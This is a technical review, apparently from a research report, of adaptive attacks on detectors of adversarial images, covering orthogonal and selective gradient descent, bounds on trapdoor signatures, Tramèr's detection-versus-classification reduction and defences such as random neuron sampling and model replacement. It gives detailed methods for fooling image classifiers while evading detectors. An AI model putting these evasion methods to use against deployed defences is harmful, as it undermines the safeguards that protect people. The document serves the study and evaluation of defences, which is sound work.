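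A detector makes attackers weight one goal against another, a problem they had mostly escaped. Early attacks looked for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and used a weighted penalty to push for a wrong answer. PGD needs no weight because it raises the classifier's loss directly and enforces the limit on change by clipping. Clipping can't enforce the added condition of evading the detector, so the attack needs a weight again.

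A weight that suits the finished attack may be wrong earlier in the search. At the start, the classifier labels the image correctly and the detector should not flag it. Near the end, the classifier may already be fooled, and the attack may only need to evade the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues note that in the worst case no single weight works throughout the search, so the attacker would have to keep adjusting it.

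### Alternating steps

Carlini's improved attack doesn't use the weight. Before each step, it checks whether the current image fools the classifier. If so, the step only lowers the similarity to the signature; otherwise, it only raises the classifier's loss. After each step, the attack clips the image back to the limit. Bryniarski and colleagues call their version of this method selective gradient descent.

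The rule stops using the allowance to fool the classifier as soon as the classifier is wrong. Each step follows the gradient of only one aim, so an aim with a much larger gradient can't dominate the other. The attacker still has to choose a step size, but no longer has to decide how to weight similarity against loss.

The drawback is that the two kinds of step often point in nearly opposite directions. In the two-feature example, the shortest route fools the classifier but has a similarity of 0.857. A large detection step might lower the similarity to 0.60 without changing the route's length, but h₁ + 0.6h₂ would then be only 0.926, too low to fool the classifier. A classifier step in the direction (1, 0.6) brings the total back to 1 but raises the similarity to 0.62, undoing a small part of the detection step's gain. When the two gradients conflict more strongly, the search can spend most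 of its steps undoing earlier ones.

### Steps at right angles

Carlini's remedy was to remove the part of each classifier step that affects detection. Write g_x for the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, and g_d for the gradient of the similarity. A small step v changes the similarity by about g_d · v, so a step at right angles to g_d leaves it nearly unchanged. To get one, subtract some multiple c of g_d from g_x and choose c so that the result has no component along g_d:

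$$g_d\cdot(g_x-c\,g_d)=g_d\cdot g_x-c\,\|g_d\|^2=0
\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=\frac{g_d\cdot g_x}{\|g_d\|^2}$$

The step is therefore

$$v=g_x-g_d\,\frac{g_d\cdot g_x}{\|g_d\|^2}$$

If g_x = (2, 1) and g_d = (1, 0), then g_d · g_x = 2 and ‖g_d‖² = 1, so v = (2, 1) − 2(1, 0) = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to g_d. An unaltered classifier step would have raised the similarity at a rate of 2.

The formula printed in Carlini's note has a different denominator, ‖g_d‖‖g_x‖. With the same two gradients, ‖g_x‖ is √5, so the printed version subtracts only 2/√5, or 0.894, times g_d. The result is (1.106, 1), and its product with g_d is 1.106 instead of 0. The step removes less than half of the unwanted component. In general, what remains is

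$$g_d\cdot g_x\left(1-\frac{\|g_d\|}{\|g_x\|}\right)$$

which is zero only if the two gradients have equal norms, or if they were at right angles already. When g_d is the longer of the two, the printed formula subtracts too much. The reported AUC is a measurement on images that the attack produced, so a misprint in the formula would not affect it. Anyone who rebuilt the attack from the printed formula would get a less efficient search.

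A small corrected step never lowers the classifier's loss, but it makes slower progress than the unaltered step. If the angle between the gradients is φ, the corrected step raises the loss at sin²φ times the unaltered rate, which is one fifth in the numerical example. If the gradients are parallel, the corrected step is zero, and the attack cannot fool the classifier without also affecting detection.

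In the two-feature example, the right-angle step moves along h itself. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so this is the only direction at right angles to its gradient. Detection steps therefore turn the attack, and classifier steps stretch it. After the turn to a similarity of 0.60, stretching h from 0.857 to 0.926 fools the classifier again and leaves the similarity at 0.60. The ordinary classifier step needed a slightly shorter length, 0.916, but gave up some similarity.

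The improved attack cut the detector's AUC from 0.46 to 0.02. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless images, the detector caught none of the attacks. Carlini kept the same 8/255 limit on image changes, so the gain came from a better search. He gives no separate AUC for alternating steps without the right-angle correction, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. He expects both versions to reach the same result given enough steps, and values the correction mainly because it gets there sooner.

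An AUC of 0.02 means that an attack nearly always looks less like the trapdoor than a harmless image does. That is further than an attacker needs to go, and it could expose the attack if the defender also flagged images with unusually low similarity. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that penalizes unusually low scores as well as high ones. It standardizes each of its two scores against harmless images and adds their squares, so a score far below normal counts against an image as much as one far above. An attacker facing such a detector has to aim for ordinary scores instead of the lowest possible ones.

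### When a right angle is not quite a right angle

The right-angle step leaves the detector's score unchanged only to a first approximation. A larger step can still change it, because the score is not a linear function of the input. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a paper on training detectors to withstand attacks, slightly overstates this when it describes the step as ensuring progress without violating conditions the attack has already met.

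Clipping can also change the angle between the step and g_d. Suppose g_d is (1, 1) and the step is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. If the second pixel is already at its lower limit, clipping cancels that part of the step, so the image moves by (1, 0) and the similarity rises.

Many PGD attacks also keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so that every pixel moves by the same amount. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on transferring detectors between networks, uses sign steps to make its training examples. If g_d is (2, 1), the step (1, −2) is at right angles to it, but taking signs turns the step into (1, −1), which raises the similarity. Bryniarski and colleagues define their steps using the full gradient, which avoids this problem but not the one caused by clipping.

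The method can still be useful because the next detection step can repair a small rise in similarity. Its right angles therefore only have to be roughly correct most of the time. They help the search but don't guarantee that the finished image passes the detector, so the attacker still has to check it.

### Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent against four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues generalized Carlini's improved attack into a method called Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent. They correct the classifier steps to avoid disturbing the detector's score, and also correct the detection steps to avoid disturbing the classifier's loss. The method uses whatever score the detector computes instead of the similarity to a signature, so it can attack detectors that have no signature.

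Their printed formula also has a mistake. Under the usual notation for projection, it subtracts a multiple of the classifier's gradient from that gradient, which changes its length but not its direction. The accompanying text makes clear that they meant the result to be at right angles to the detector's gradient.

In 2021 they tested the method and selective gradient descent, the version without the correction, against four published detectors. The attacker had full access to the classifier and the detector. Each attack had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any wrong label. They used L∞ limits of 0.01 and 0.031 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The larger limit is the commonly used 8/255.

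The detectors look for different things:

- The trapdoor defence of Shan and colleagues compares feature vectors with signatures.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to tell clean from adversarial inputs by the activity in some of the classifier's later layers.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed version of the image. Its designers expected the two to disagree on adversarial images, which tend to lie near sharply curved boundaries between labels.
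- SPAM uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images.

The first three tests used CIFAR-10, and the SPAM test used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table shows the share of attacks that produced the chosen label and passed the detector. The 5% and 50% figures are the detector's false positive rates.

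| Detector | Limit | Orthogonal, 5% | Orthogonal, 50% | Selective, 5% | Selective, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 0.01 | 100% | 93% | 99.8% | 50.5% |
| Trapdoor | 0.031 | 100% | 92% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 0.01 | 37.4% | 16.3% | 83% | 44.1% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 0.031 | 100% | 71.8% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 0.01 | 93.1% | 76.6% | 91.1% | 49.1% |
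| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 0.031 | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 88.6% |
| SPAM | 0.01 | 98.8% | 54% | not run | not run |
| SPAM | 0.031 | 100% | 62% | not run | not run |

Bryniarski and colleagues report that attacks in the original evaluations succeeded 2% of the time against the trapdoor defence, at most 13% against Dense Layer Analysis, at most 9% against the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector and 3% against SPAM. At the larger limit and a 5% false positive rate, the new attacks succeeded essentially every time against all four. They took a few minutes on a single graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet.

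A 50% false positive rate is useful as an extreme test. A detector that rejects half of all harmless images has no practical use, but an attack that still passes it would pass a realistic threshold by a large margin. Against the trapdoor defence and the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, the right-angle correction made little difference at a 5% false positive rate but a large difference at 50%. Selective steps alone were enough to pass the 5% threshold, and the correction lowered the detectors' scores further.

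The result was reversed for Dense Layer Analysis. At the smaller limit, selective steps succeeded 83% of the time and orthogonal steps 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that making a step orthogonal removes any effect it has on the other aim, even a helpful one. For example, a step against the classifier might also have lowered the detector's score, and the correction would remove that benefit. An evaluation that used only the orthogonal attack at this limit would have measured less than half the success rate of the selective attack, and so overstated the detector's robustness.

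The paper's claims slightly overstate these figures. The text gives a success rate above 99.9% against the trapdoor defence at a 50% false positive rate, but the tabulated rates are 93% and 92%. The abstract reports that the attacks reduced all four methods to 0% accuracy with a 0% detection rate, which is true at the larger limit and a 5% false positive rate but not in every setting in the table.

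The SPAM result comes from a rebuilt detector, because the original code was hard to use. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network and made a smooth approximation of its pixel statistics, since the originals count rounded values and give no usable gradient. They didn't test the richer set of statistics that the detector's designers had also proposed. The attack could rarely make an altered image look less suspicious than the original, and the AUC stayed close to 0.5. The attack still succeeded, because the altered image passed whenever the original would have.

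### Which trapdoor defence it broke

The trapdoor defence in these tests was closer to the published version than the one Carlini broke in 2020. Bryniarski and colleagues used the pre-trained CIFAR-10 model that the defence's designers released, and converted it to different software. They say it includes neuron randomisation, one of the changes Shan and colleagues made in response to Carlini's attacks. With neuron randomisation, the owner leaves out the same random sample of neurons when computing the signature and when checking an input.

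They first checked that the converted detector still worked by running the simple one-step gradient attack. It reduced the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector recognised the attacks with an AUC of 0.994. They then sent the images from their own attack to the defence's designers, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector. This rules out the possibility that the attack succeeded only because the conversion had damaged the defence.

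The 2021 test shows that leaving out some neurons doesn't save the defence if the attacker knows which ones, but it doesn't show what happens when the attacker has to guess. Bryniarski and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the detector, while Shan and colleagues had suggested that an owner could keep switching to new random subsets during use. An attack that passes with one subset may not pass with another that the owner draws later. Bryniarski and colleagues also don't give the share of neurons that the detector used, although that share affects how well randomisation works.

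### The search method and the size of the allowance

Bryniarski and colleagues warned researchers against applying their attack blindly, because a different defence might need a different way to avoid waste. Testers still use both older approaches. For instance, *GeoDetect* (2026) includes selective gradient descent and a weighted objective among its adaptive attacks.

Better search methods matter less once an attack already makes good use of the changes it is allowed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their trained detector with three search procedures, all limited to changes of 8/255. On each dataset, the share of attacks that got past the detector varied by less than one percentage point between procedures. This suggests that small improvements to the search would not have changed the result much. It doesn't rule out a stronger attack of another kind, because all three procedures included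 the detector in the objective.

The limit on the size of the change seems to have mattered more. The L2 attack, which could make a change of length 3.0, nearly always got past the detector on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. It did far worse on STL-10, whose images are larger. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 colour values, so changing every one by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of only 1.74. The L2 attacker therefore had a much larger allowance on these images. An original STL-10 image has 27,648 values, and the same calculation gives 5.2, so the L2 limit was tighter there by this measure. The attacks also differed in method, which could account for some of the gap, but the pattern matches the two-feature example, in which allowing a slightly longer change can make an attack succeed when no choice of weight or direction would have worked under the tighter limit.

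## Why can moving away from caught examples be enough, and when is it not?

A better search helps an attacker only if the detector has a blind spot within reach. Repulsion relies on four assumptions:

- The detector flags only some of the inputs that fool the classifier.
- Some of the inputs it misses lie within the allowed change from the original image.
- An input that is unlike the caught examples by the attacker's measure also looks less suspicious by the detector's measure.
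- A practical search can find such an input.

Carlini's attacks on the trapdoor defence succeeded, which required all four conditions to hold. Other detectors may violate any of them.

### What the trapdoor theorem proves

Shan and colleagues assume that adding the trapdoor pattern Δ to an input makes the network assign the label t with probability at least 1 − μ. They conclude that if an attack's feature vector has a cosine similarity close to 1 to that of the patterned image, the attack also gets the label t with probability at least 1 − μ. A second theorem covers attackers whose images come from a different distribution than the owner's. If the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between the two distributions, the guaranteed probability falls to 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, if the trapdoor works 97% of the time and ρ is 0.05, at least 92% of such attacks get the label t.

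So resembling a trapdoor is enough for an attack to succeed. But the detector relies on the converse, that every successful attack resembles a trapdoor. This doesn't follow, because an attack could succeed without resembling one.

Shan and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the trapdoor a sufficient but not a necessary condition for a successful attack. To argue that successful attacks will use the trapdoor anyway, they rely on tests in which at least 94% of ordinary attacks ended up near one. That figure shows where ordinary searches stop, but it is little evidence of where else successful attacks exist. A repulsion term sends the search to those other places.

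The proof is also loose in treating two feature vectors with a cosine near 1 as nearly equal, since (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a cosine of exactly 1 but very different lengths. This probably matters little, because the network's last layer is linear, so lengthening a feature vector usually doesn't change which label scores highest.

Other defences have similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues found weak regions in adversarially trained networks. Two defences with mathematical guarantees had them too, because their developers could optimise the guarantees only on training data. These results support the idea that a defence learned from examples covers only part of the input space. However, the researchers accept that the first step of their attack, altering the original image, is outside the usual limit on changes.

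### How much one signature can cover

An attacker can limit the detector to catching half of the attacks by picking at random between two adversarial examples of the same image whose feature vectors are perpendicular. Carlini proposed this 50% cap, which holds only if the threshold is at least 1/√2, or about 0.707. Below that, one signature can flag both examples.

The same reasoning extends to any number of directions. The bound that follows is this report's own. Let u₁, …, u_k be mutually perpendicular feature vectors and s the signature, all scaled to length 1. The similarities are then the coordinates of s along k perpendicular axes, and by Pythagoras's theorem

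$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s\cdot u_i)^2\le 1$$

If the signature flags all k vectors at threshold t, every similarity is above t and the sum is above kt². So kt² must be less than 1, which gives

$$k<\frac{1}{t^2}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, one signature can flag at most three perpendicular directions. A signature pointing equally along all three has a similarity of 0.577 to each. If an attacker had 25 perpendicular directions to choose from, the owner would need at least nine signatures to cover them all. With only one signature, the owner would catch at most 12% of attacks if the attacker chose among the directions at random.

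| Threshold | Most perpendicular directions one signature can flag | Fewest signatures that could cover 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 2 |

Attacks don't have to be exactly perpendicular for a limit to apply. Suppose that no two of them have a similarity above c. The similarities of s to the k vectors add up to at most the length of u₁ + … + u_k, and the square of that length is at most k + k(k − 1)c. If each similarity is above t, it follows that

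$$k<\frac{1-c}{t^2-c}\qquad\text{when } c<t^2$$

At a threshold of 0.8, one signature can flag at most three attacks whose similarities to one another are 0.5 or less. If the upper limit on those similarities, c, rises to t², which is 0.64 here, one signature could in principle flag any number of attacks. For a pair of attacks, the 50% cap applies whenever the angle between them is at least twice the threshold angle, so 52 degrees is enough at a threshold of 0.9.

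### Do attacks differ that much?

The bound doesn't show that an attacker can find such varied attacks. Carlini offers the perpendicular pair as a hypothetical and doesn't report finding one.

Both examples must be within the allowed change from the same image. In the two-feature case from the previous section, turning to a right angle required a change of 1.667, but the limit was 1. Both examples also need the same wrong label, because the trapdoor detector compares each input with the signature for its predicted label. If the network labels one example a cat and the other a lorry, the detector can flag both, however different they are.

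The network's features make right angles even harder to achieve. Shan and colleagues used networks whose neurons output zero instead of any negative value. The dot product of two feature vectors is therefore a sum of terms that are never negative, so the vectors are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 channels in its last convolutional layer. If each channel supplies one feature, 25 mutually perpendicular vectors would have fewer than three neurons each, on average. The MNIST network has 512 neurons in the corresponding layer, or about 20 per vector. A trained network is unlikely to separate attacks on the same label this completely, because the last layer calculates that label's score from the same neurons every time.

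Features without negative values are a problem for the owner too, because harmless images can't have a negative similarity to the signature, and any neurons they share with it raise the similarity. This may force the owner to set a high threshold, at which one signature covers fewer directions. The version of the bound that allows some similarity between attacks is therefore more realistic than the table, but the work discussed here doesn't include a measurement of the c an attacker could achieve against a trapdoored network.

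### How many directions can an attack take?

Researchers have measured the variety of attacks in pixels. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for perpendicular changes to a single image that each fool the network. Close to the image, the classifier's loss is roughly linear, so a change r raises it by about g · r, where g is the gradient. If the loss has to rise by γ and the change can have a length of ε, each direction needs a cosine with the gradient of at least

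$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}$$

They proved that the largest possible number of perpendicular directions with this much alignment is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of pixels if that is smaller. This is the same count as for the signature, with the gradient in place of s. The paper prints the formula for α upside down and also wrongly describes the number of directions as growing with the required rise in loss, when it shrinks.

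In 2017 tests on MNIST with an L2 limit of 5, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled a fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. The most vulnerable images had over 200. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%, so the attacks filled a continuous region. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, had far fewer such directions, with 15 that fooled the first network and about 2 that also fooled the second.

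An L2 limit of 5 is generous for MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's density attack needed a change of 3.81, and people start to notice changes of that size. According to the formula, halving the limit divides the number of directions by four, leaving roughly 11 on the fully connected network and 4 on the convolutional one.

These directions are perpendicular in pixel space, but not necessarily in feature space. A network can give nearly the same feature vector to two images whose pixels changed in unrelated ways, and a trapdoor encourages this. So we can't assume that the figure of 25 directions applies to the table of signatures.

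Tramèr and colleagues also tried a method much like strict repulsion, which found the best attack and then searched only at right angles to it. On average it produced only one direction, the original attack, because the best attack lies along the gradient and a change at right angles to the gradient hardly affects the loss. The method that found 44 directions didn't have to include the best one. If 44 mutually perpendicular directions are equally aligned with the gradient, each is about 81 degrees away from it. An attacker who insists on 90 degrees from a strong caught example may therefore find nothing, while one who accepts 81 degrees has dozens of options. The comparison isn't exact, because the right-angle method required a network with a different activation function.

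So failing to find more attacks is weak evidence that there aren't any. A third method, which searched only where the network is exactly linear, found between two and three directions on average.

### Attacks restricted to fewer dimensions

Instead of counting directions, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, took some away. They let PGD change only a random selection of an image's colour values and recorded how often it succeeded. On 10,000 ImageNet images, the success rate dropped sharply only when the attacker could change fewer than about 10% of the values. Success depended on the limit and the available share of dimensions through a single quantity:

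$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q}$$

Here dim V is the number of dimensions the attacker can use, dim X is the total number, and q is 1 for an L∞ limit and 2 for an L2 limit. Under an L∞ limit, an attacker who can change half the values by 8/255 does about as well as one who can change all of them by 4/255. Under an L2 limit, losing half the dimensions has about the same effect as lowering the limit by 29%.

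By this formula, blocking 25 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would use up about 0.4% of an L2 attacker's allowance. That estimate is too low, because Godfrey and colleagues removed dimensions at random, while a detector blocks the ones that attacks tend to use. If the loss function were exactly linear, blocking the gradient's direction alone would stop the attack. Their result is good evidence that an ordinary search can still succeed when many directions are blocked, as long as some useful ones remain.

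Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of everything a network takes for a given class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was over 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. After collecting many such images, they calculated

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

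where each λ is the variance of the images along one of a set of perpendicular axes. If the images vary equally along ten axes and not at all along the others, d is 10. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10.

They argue that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every image, so a small change is always enough to enter it. Some of the measured dimension may come from the method, since random noise already varies along every axis before anyone adjusts it. In their simplified model, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises. This supports the trend, but it doesn't show that a small change is enough, because the remaining distance of about 7 is four times the largest L2 change that a limit of 8/255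 allows on a CIFAR-10 image.

Across 18 networks, those with a lower dimension resisted attacks better, and in those networks images were further from the wrong class's region. So an owner may be able to reduce the room for repulsion by making the classifier itself more robust. But even the most robust networks had far higher dimensions than the photographs did.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

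We can also expect blind spots within the allowed change for a more general reason. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector with no blind spots within ε could be turned into a classifier that resists every attack within ε/2 without rejecting any inputs.

Take an image x that the system labels correctly and doesn't flag. Suppose that within ε of x, it flags every altered image that it would otherwise label wrongly. The new classifier works in two steps:

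1. Run the detector on the input. If the input passes, return its label.
2. If the detector flags the input, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that passes, and return that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If x̂ passes the detector, its label is right because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector flags x̂, the search is certain to find an image that passes, because x itself passes and is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different image, x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, so its label must be right too. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

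Conversely, a classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be used to detect attacks of size up to ε. The owner flags any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. Suppose an attacker could move x by up to ε, get a wrong label and still pass. Every image within ε/2 of the attacked one would then have the same wrong label, including the point halfway back to x. But that point is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so no such attack is possible.

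The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr cites from 2021, trained without extra images, correctly classified about 79% of test images under attacks of up to 4/255. Unless a slower classifier could do much better, no detector trained on the same data could avoid blind spots within 8/255 of many more images than that. For roughly the other fifth, the system would misclassify the original image, flag it needlessly, or have a blind spot nearby.

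Tramèr used this to check the claims for 14 published detectors. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 within an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't adapted to them.

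He didn't include the trapdoor defence, but his formula can be applied to it by adding the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error. On CIFAR-10 these are 5%, at most 6% and 13.1%, which implies robust accuracy of at least 76% at 8/255, the limit Carlini used. This is slightly below 79%, so the check would not have flagged the defence, even though Carlini broke it almost completely at that same limit. Failing the check is a reason to doubt a claim, but a defence that passes may still not be robust.

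### What the reduction leaves open

The classifier in Tramèr's proof is impractical because its second step requires an exhaustive search that nobody can do efficiently for a deep network. A fast detector could therefore exist even where no fast classifier does. Tramèr leaves the question open but doubts that this possibility matters much. His construction needs no extra data, and lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computing power. For example, adversarial training already makes networks fully robust on their CIFAR-10 training images.

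The theorem closely fits the results for systems with mathematical guarantees, which a stronger attack can't overturn. In the results he compares, the best certified detector covered 37% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and the best certified classifier covered 39% at 4/255. At twice those distances, the detector covered 32% and the classifier 33%.

The proof also requires a measure of change in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The size of a sticker-like patch is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which doesn't meet this requirement, so the theorem doesn't apply to such patches. The theorem also shows only that blind spots exist, not that they are unlike the examples already caught or that an attacker can find them.

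Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, consider computing power, which the theorem ignores. In their model, the attacker sends a batch of inputs and the defender answers and flags them. They prove that every classification task that a small enough circuit can learn has an attack, a defence or both, each of size about S. The attack fools every defender much smaller than √S, and those defenders flag its inputs about as often as natural ones. The defence holds against every attacker much smaller than √S. If S is a trillion circuit elements, these guarantees cover opponents with well under a million.

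Where the attack exists, the attacker doesn't need caught examples, because they can carry it out without seeing the defender's model. Repulsion fails against the defence, where one exists, unless the attacker has more computing power than the theorem allows. The guarantees are loose. In one setting, they ensure only that there is either an attack that causes errors on 21% of inputs with flag rates no more than 0.02 apart, or a defence that either keeps errors to 54% or produces a difference in flag rates of just 0.001. The attacker's inputs also don't have to be slight alterations of real images. The result is more about what is possible in principle than about any existing detector.

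*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly (2024)* cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that for some tasks in which a model generates content rather than classifying inputs, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's output.

### When repulsion fails

Repulsion can't help if every adversarial example has a property that the detector recognises. The detector in the second half of Tramèr's proof is the clearest example. If the classifier is robust within ε/2 of an image, every adversarial example within ε of that image has a differently labelled image within ε/2, so the detector flags it. This remains true however unlike the caught examples a new one is. The detector also flags every harmless image that lies within ε/2 of a differently labelled one.

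A property shared by attacks is useful to a detector only if harmless inputs rarely have it. All attacks aimed at the label "cat" raise the network's score for cats, but so do photographs of cats.

Whether moving away is enough also depends on the shape of the flagged region. A trapdoor detector flags inputs near one direction and passes everything else, so moving away from caught examples usually leads out of the flagged region. A density-based detector passes only inputs near the training data, so moving away from one caught example may just lead to another area far from that data, which the detector also flags. Carlini and Wagner's attack on a density-based detector worked because it moved towards the training data.

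Repulsion can also fail when the attacker measures similarity differently from the detector. Shan and colleagues used cosine similarity but mention straight-line distance as an alternative. Suppose the signature is (3, 4) and a detector flags any feature vector within a distance of 8 from it. An attacker who minimises cosine similarity might choose (4, −3), which is at a right angle to the signature but only 7.07 away, so the detector flags it. An attacker who maximises distance might instead choose (30, 40), which is 45 away, but a cosine detector would score it as a perfect match. Similar errors can arise if the attacker uses a different layer or a substitute network, or if prompts meant to differ from one another vary only in wording.

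Finally, there may be no undetected adversarial example within the allowed perturbation. For the 37% of CIFAR-10 images covered by the certified detector in Tramèr's comparison, no change of up to 8/255 can both fool the classifier and avoid detection, whatever search the attacker uses. The other 63% have no such guarantee, though a successful attack may not exist for all of them.

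## Can the defender win by changing or retraining the detector?

Repulsion works best against a detector that stays the same. The defender can vary the signature at random, plant more trapdoors, replace the whole model after a leak, or retrain the detector on attacks that got past it. Researchers have tried all four, and some of these defenses made the attacker work much harder than others.

### Random signatures

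After Carlini's attacks broke the trapdoor defence in 2020, Shan and colleagues tested whether they could make the attacks less effective by comparing only a random sample of neurons with the signature. A trapdoor affects most of the network, so the owner has many samples to choose from. In their traffic-sign network, about 900 neurons drawn at random from the layers after the first two were enough to catch over 96% of ordinary attacks. The owner can switch to a new sample at any time with almost no computation.

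Suppose the signature is (3, 3, 1, 1) and the attacker has found an input with the feature vector (1, 1, 3, 3). Over all four neurons the similarity is 12/20, or 0.6, which is below the detector's threshold of 0.8, so the detector misses the input. If the owner compares only the first two neurons, the vectors are (3, 3) and (1, 1). Their similarity is 1, so the detector flags the input. The last two neurons also give 1, and the other four possible pairs give 0.6, so an owner who picks a pair at random catches this input a third of the time. The similarity of harmless inputs also depends on which neurons are sampled, so a small sample can raise more false alarms unless the owner adjusts the threshold for it.

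On MNIST, using 5% of the neurons cut the success rate of the oracle attack, in which the attacker knows the trapdoor exactly, from nearly 90% to 40%. If 20 of the 50 attacks behind the 40% figure succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 54%, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain.

A 40% success rate is also high for an attacker who can try again. If the owner draws a new sample for every input and each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, the attacker gets through within three attempts 78% of the time and within five 92% of the time. The attempts may not be independent, because some inputs may resemble the trapdoor under almost any sample.

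An attacker can also account for the sampling by lowering the average similarity over many random samples, so that the input passes under most of them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner beat a detector based on randomised copies of a network in much the same way. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, attacked a detector that adds random noise to each image and checks how the classifier's output changes. They included noisy copies in the attack's objective, and the detector then caught at most 2.2% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

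That detector averages over 256 noisy copies, which makes its score steadier than one based on a single sample of neurons, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the attacks Shan and colleagues describe don't average over samples, so the 40% figure may make the defence look stronger than it is. Bryniarski and colleagues' 2021 attack with full access showed that an attacker who knows which neurons the owner is using doesn't need to average.

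### Several trapdoors for one label

An owner can also plant more than one trapdoor for each label. Shan and colleagues expected extra trapdoors to cover more of the feature space, leaving the attacker fewer places to go. They also thought that adding them during training might remove some of the network's natural weaknesses.

In the 2020 tests on MNIST, extra trapdoors alone made little difference to either of Carlini's attacks. The researchers explain the oracle attack's result by noting that the attacker always knew how many trapdoors there were. Combining several trapdoors with 5% sampling kept the success rate of the vault attack, which estimates the signatures from ordinary adversarial examples, below 40%. Most of that reduction probably came from the sampling, since it had already cut the stronger oracle attack to about that level.

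The small effect fits the earlier bound, under which each extra signature covers few new directions when the threshold is high. Trapdoors may also weaken one another. In the face-recognition network, the detector caught 97.0% of one-step gradient attacks when the owner defended a single label, but 94.8% when all 1,283 labels had a trapdoor. Shan and colleagues think some trapdoors had begun to interfere with one another. This is only indirect evidence about planting several trapdoors on the same label.

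They call the results for both remedies preliminary, and write that lack of time greatly limited the defences and attacks they could explore.

### Replacing a leaked model

In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who steals a model from its owner's server. The owner notices the theft and replaces the model with a new version. The attacker can study the stolen version in full but can send only a limited number of inputs to the new one.

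Replacing the model alone gives little protection. In the 2022 tests, attacks computed on stolen versions fooled those versions 97% of the time and the next version 87%, because all the versions were trained for the same task on the same data. The proposed system, Neo, therefore combines each new version with a filter designed to detect attacks computed on the old ones.

To make the versions differ, Neo adds unrelated images to the training data. For a network that recognises ten kinds of object, the owner might add pictures of stop signs to the "cat" class in one version and a different set of pictures in the next. Neo gets these images from a generative network, which can produce a very large number of distinct sets. Each version θ minimises

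$$\sum_{x\in X_{\text{task}}}L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{l}\;\sum_{x\in X^{l}_{\text{hidden}}}L\big(f_\theta(x),l\big)$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss. The second trains the network to give label l to the hidden images assigned to l, and λ sets how much those images count. The versions then behave alike on harmless images but differ elsewhere, in ways the attacker can't predict. The extra images reduce accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points in any of the four tasks.

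The filter compares the new version, f_new, with every stolen version f₁, …, f_i. For an input that the new version labels t, it computes

$$\Delta_{\max}(x)=\max_{j\le i}\Big[L\big(f_{\text{new}}(x),t\big)-L\big(f_j(x),t\big)\Big]$$

An attack computed on a stolen version usually makes that version extremely confident in the wrong label, while the new version is less sure. If the stolen version gives the label a probability of 0.99 and the new one gives it 0.40, the losses are 0.01 and 0.92, a difference of 0.91. For a harmless image, the probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.95, and the losses would differ by only 0.02. On CIFAR-10, the loss difference for harmless images stayed below 0.5.

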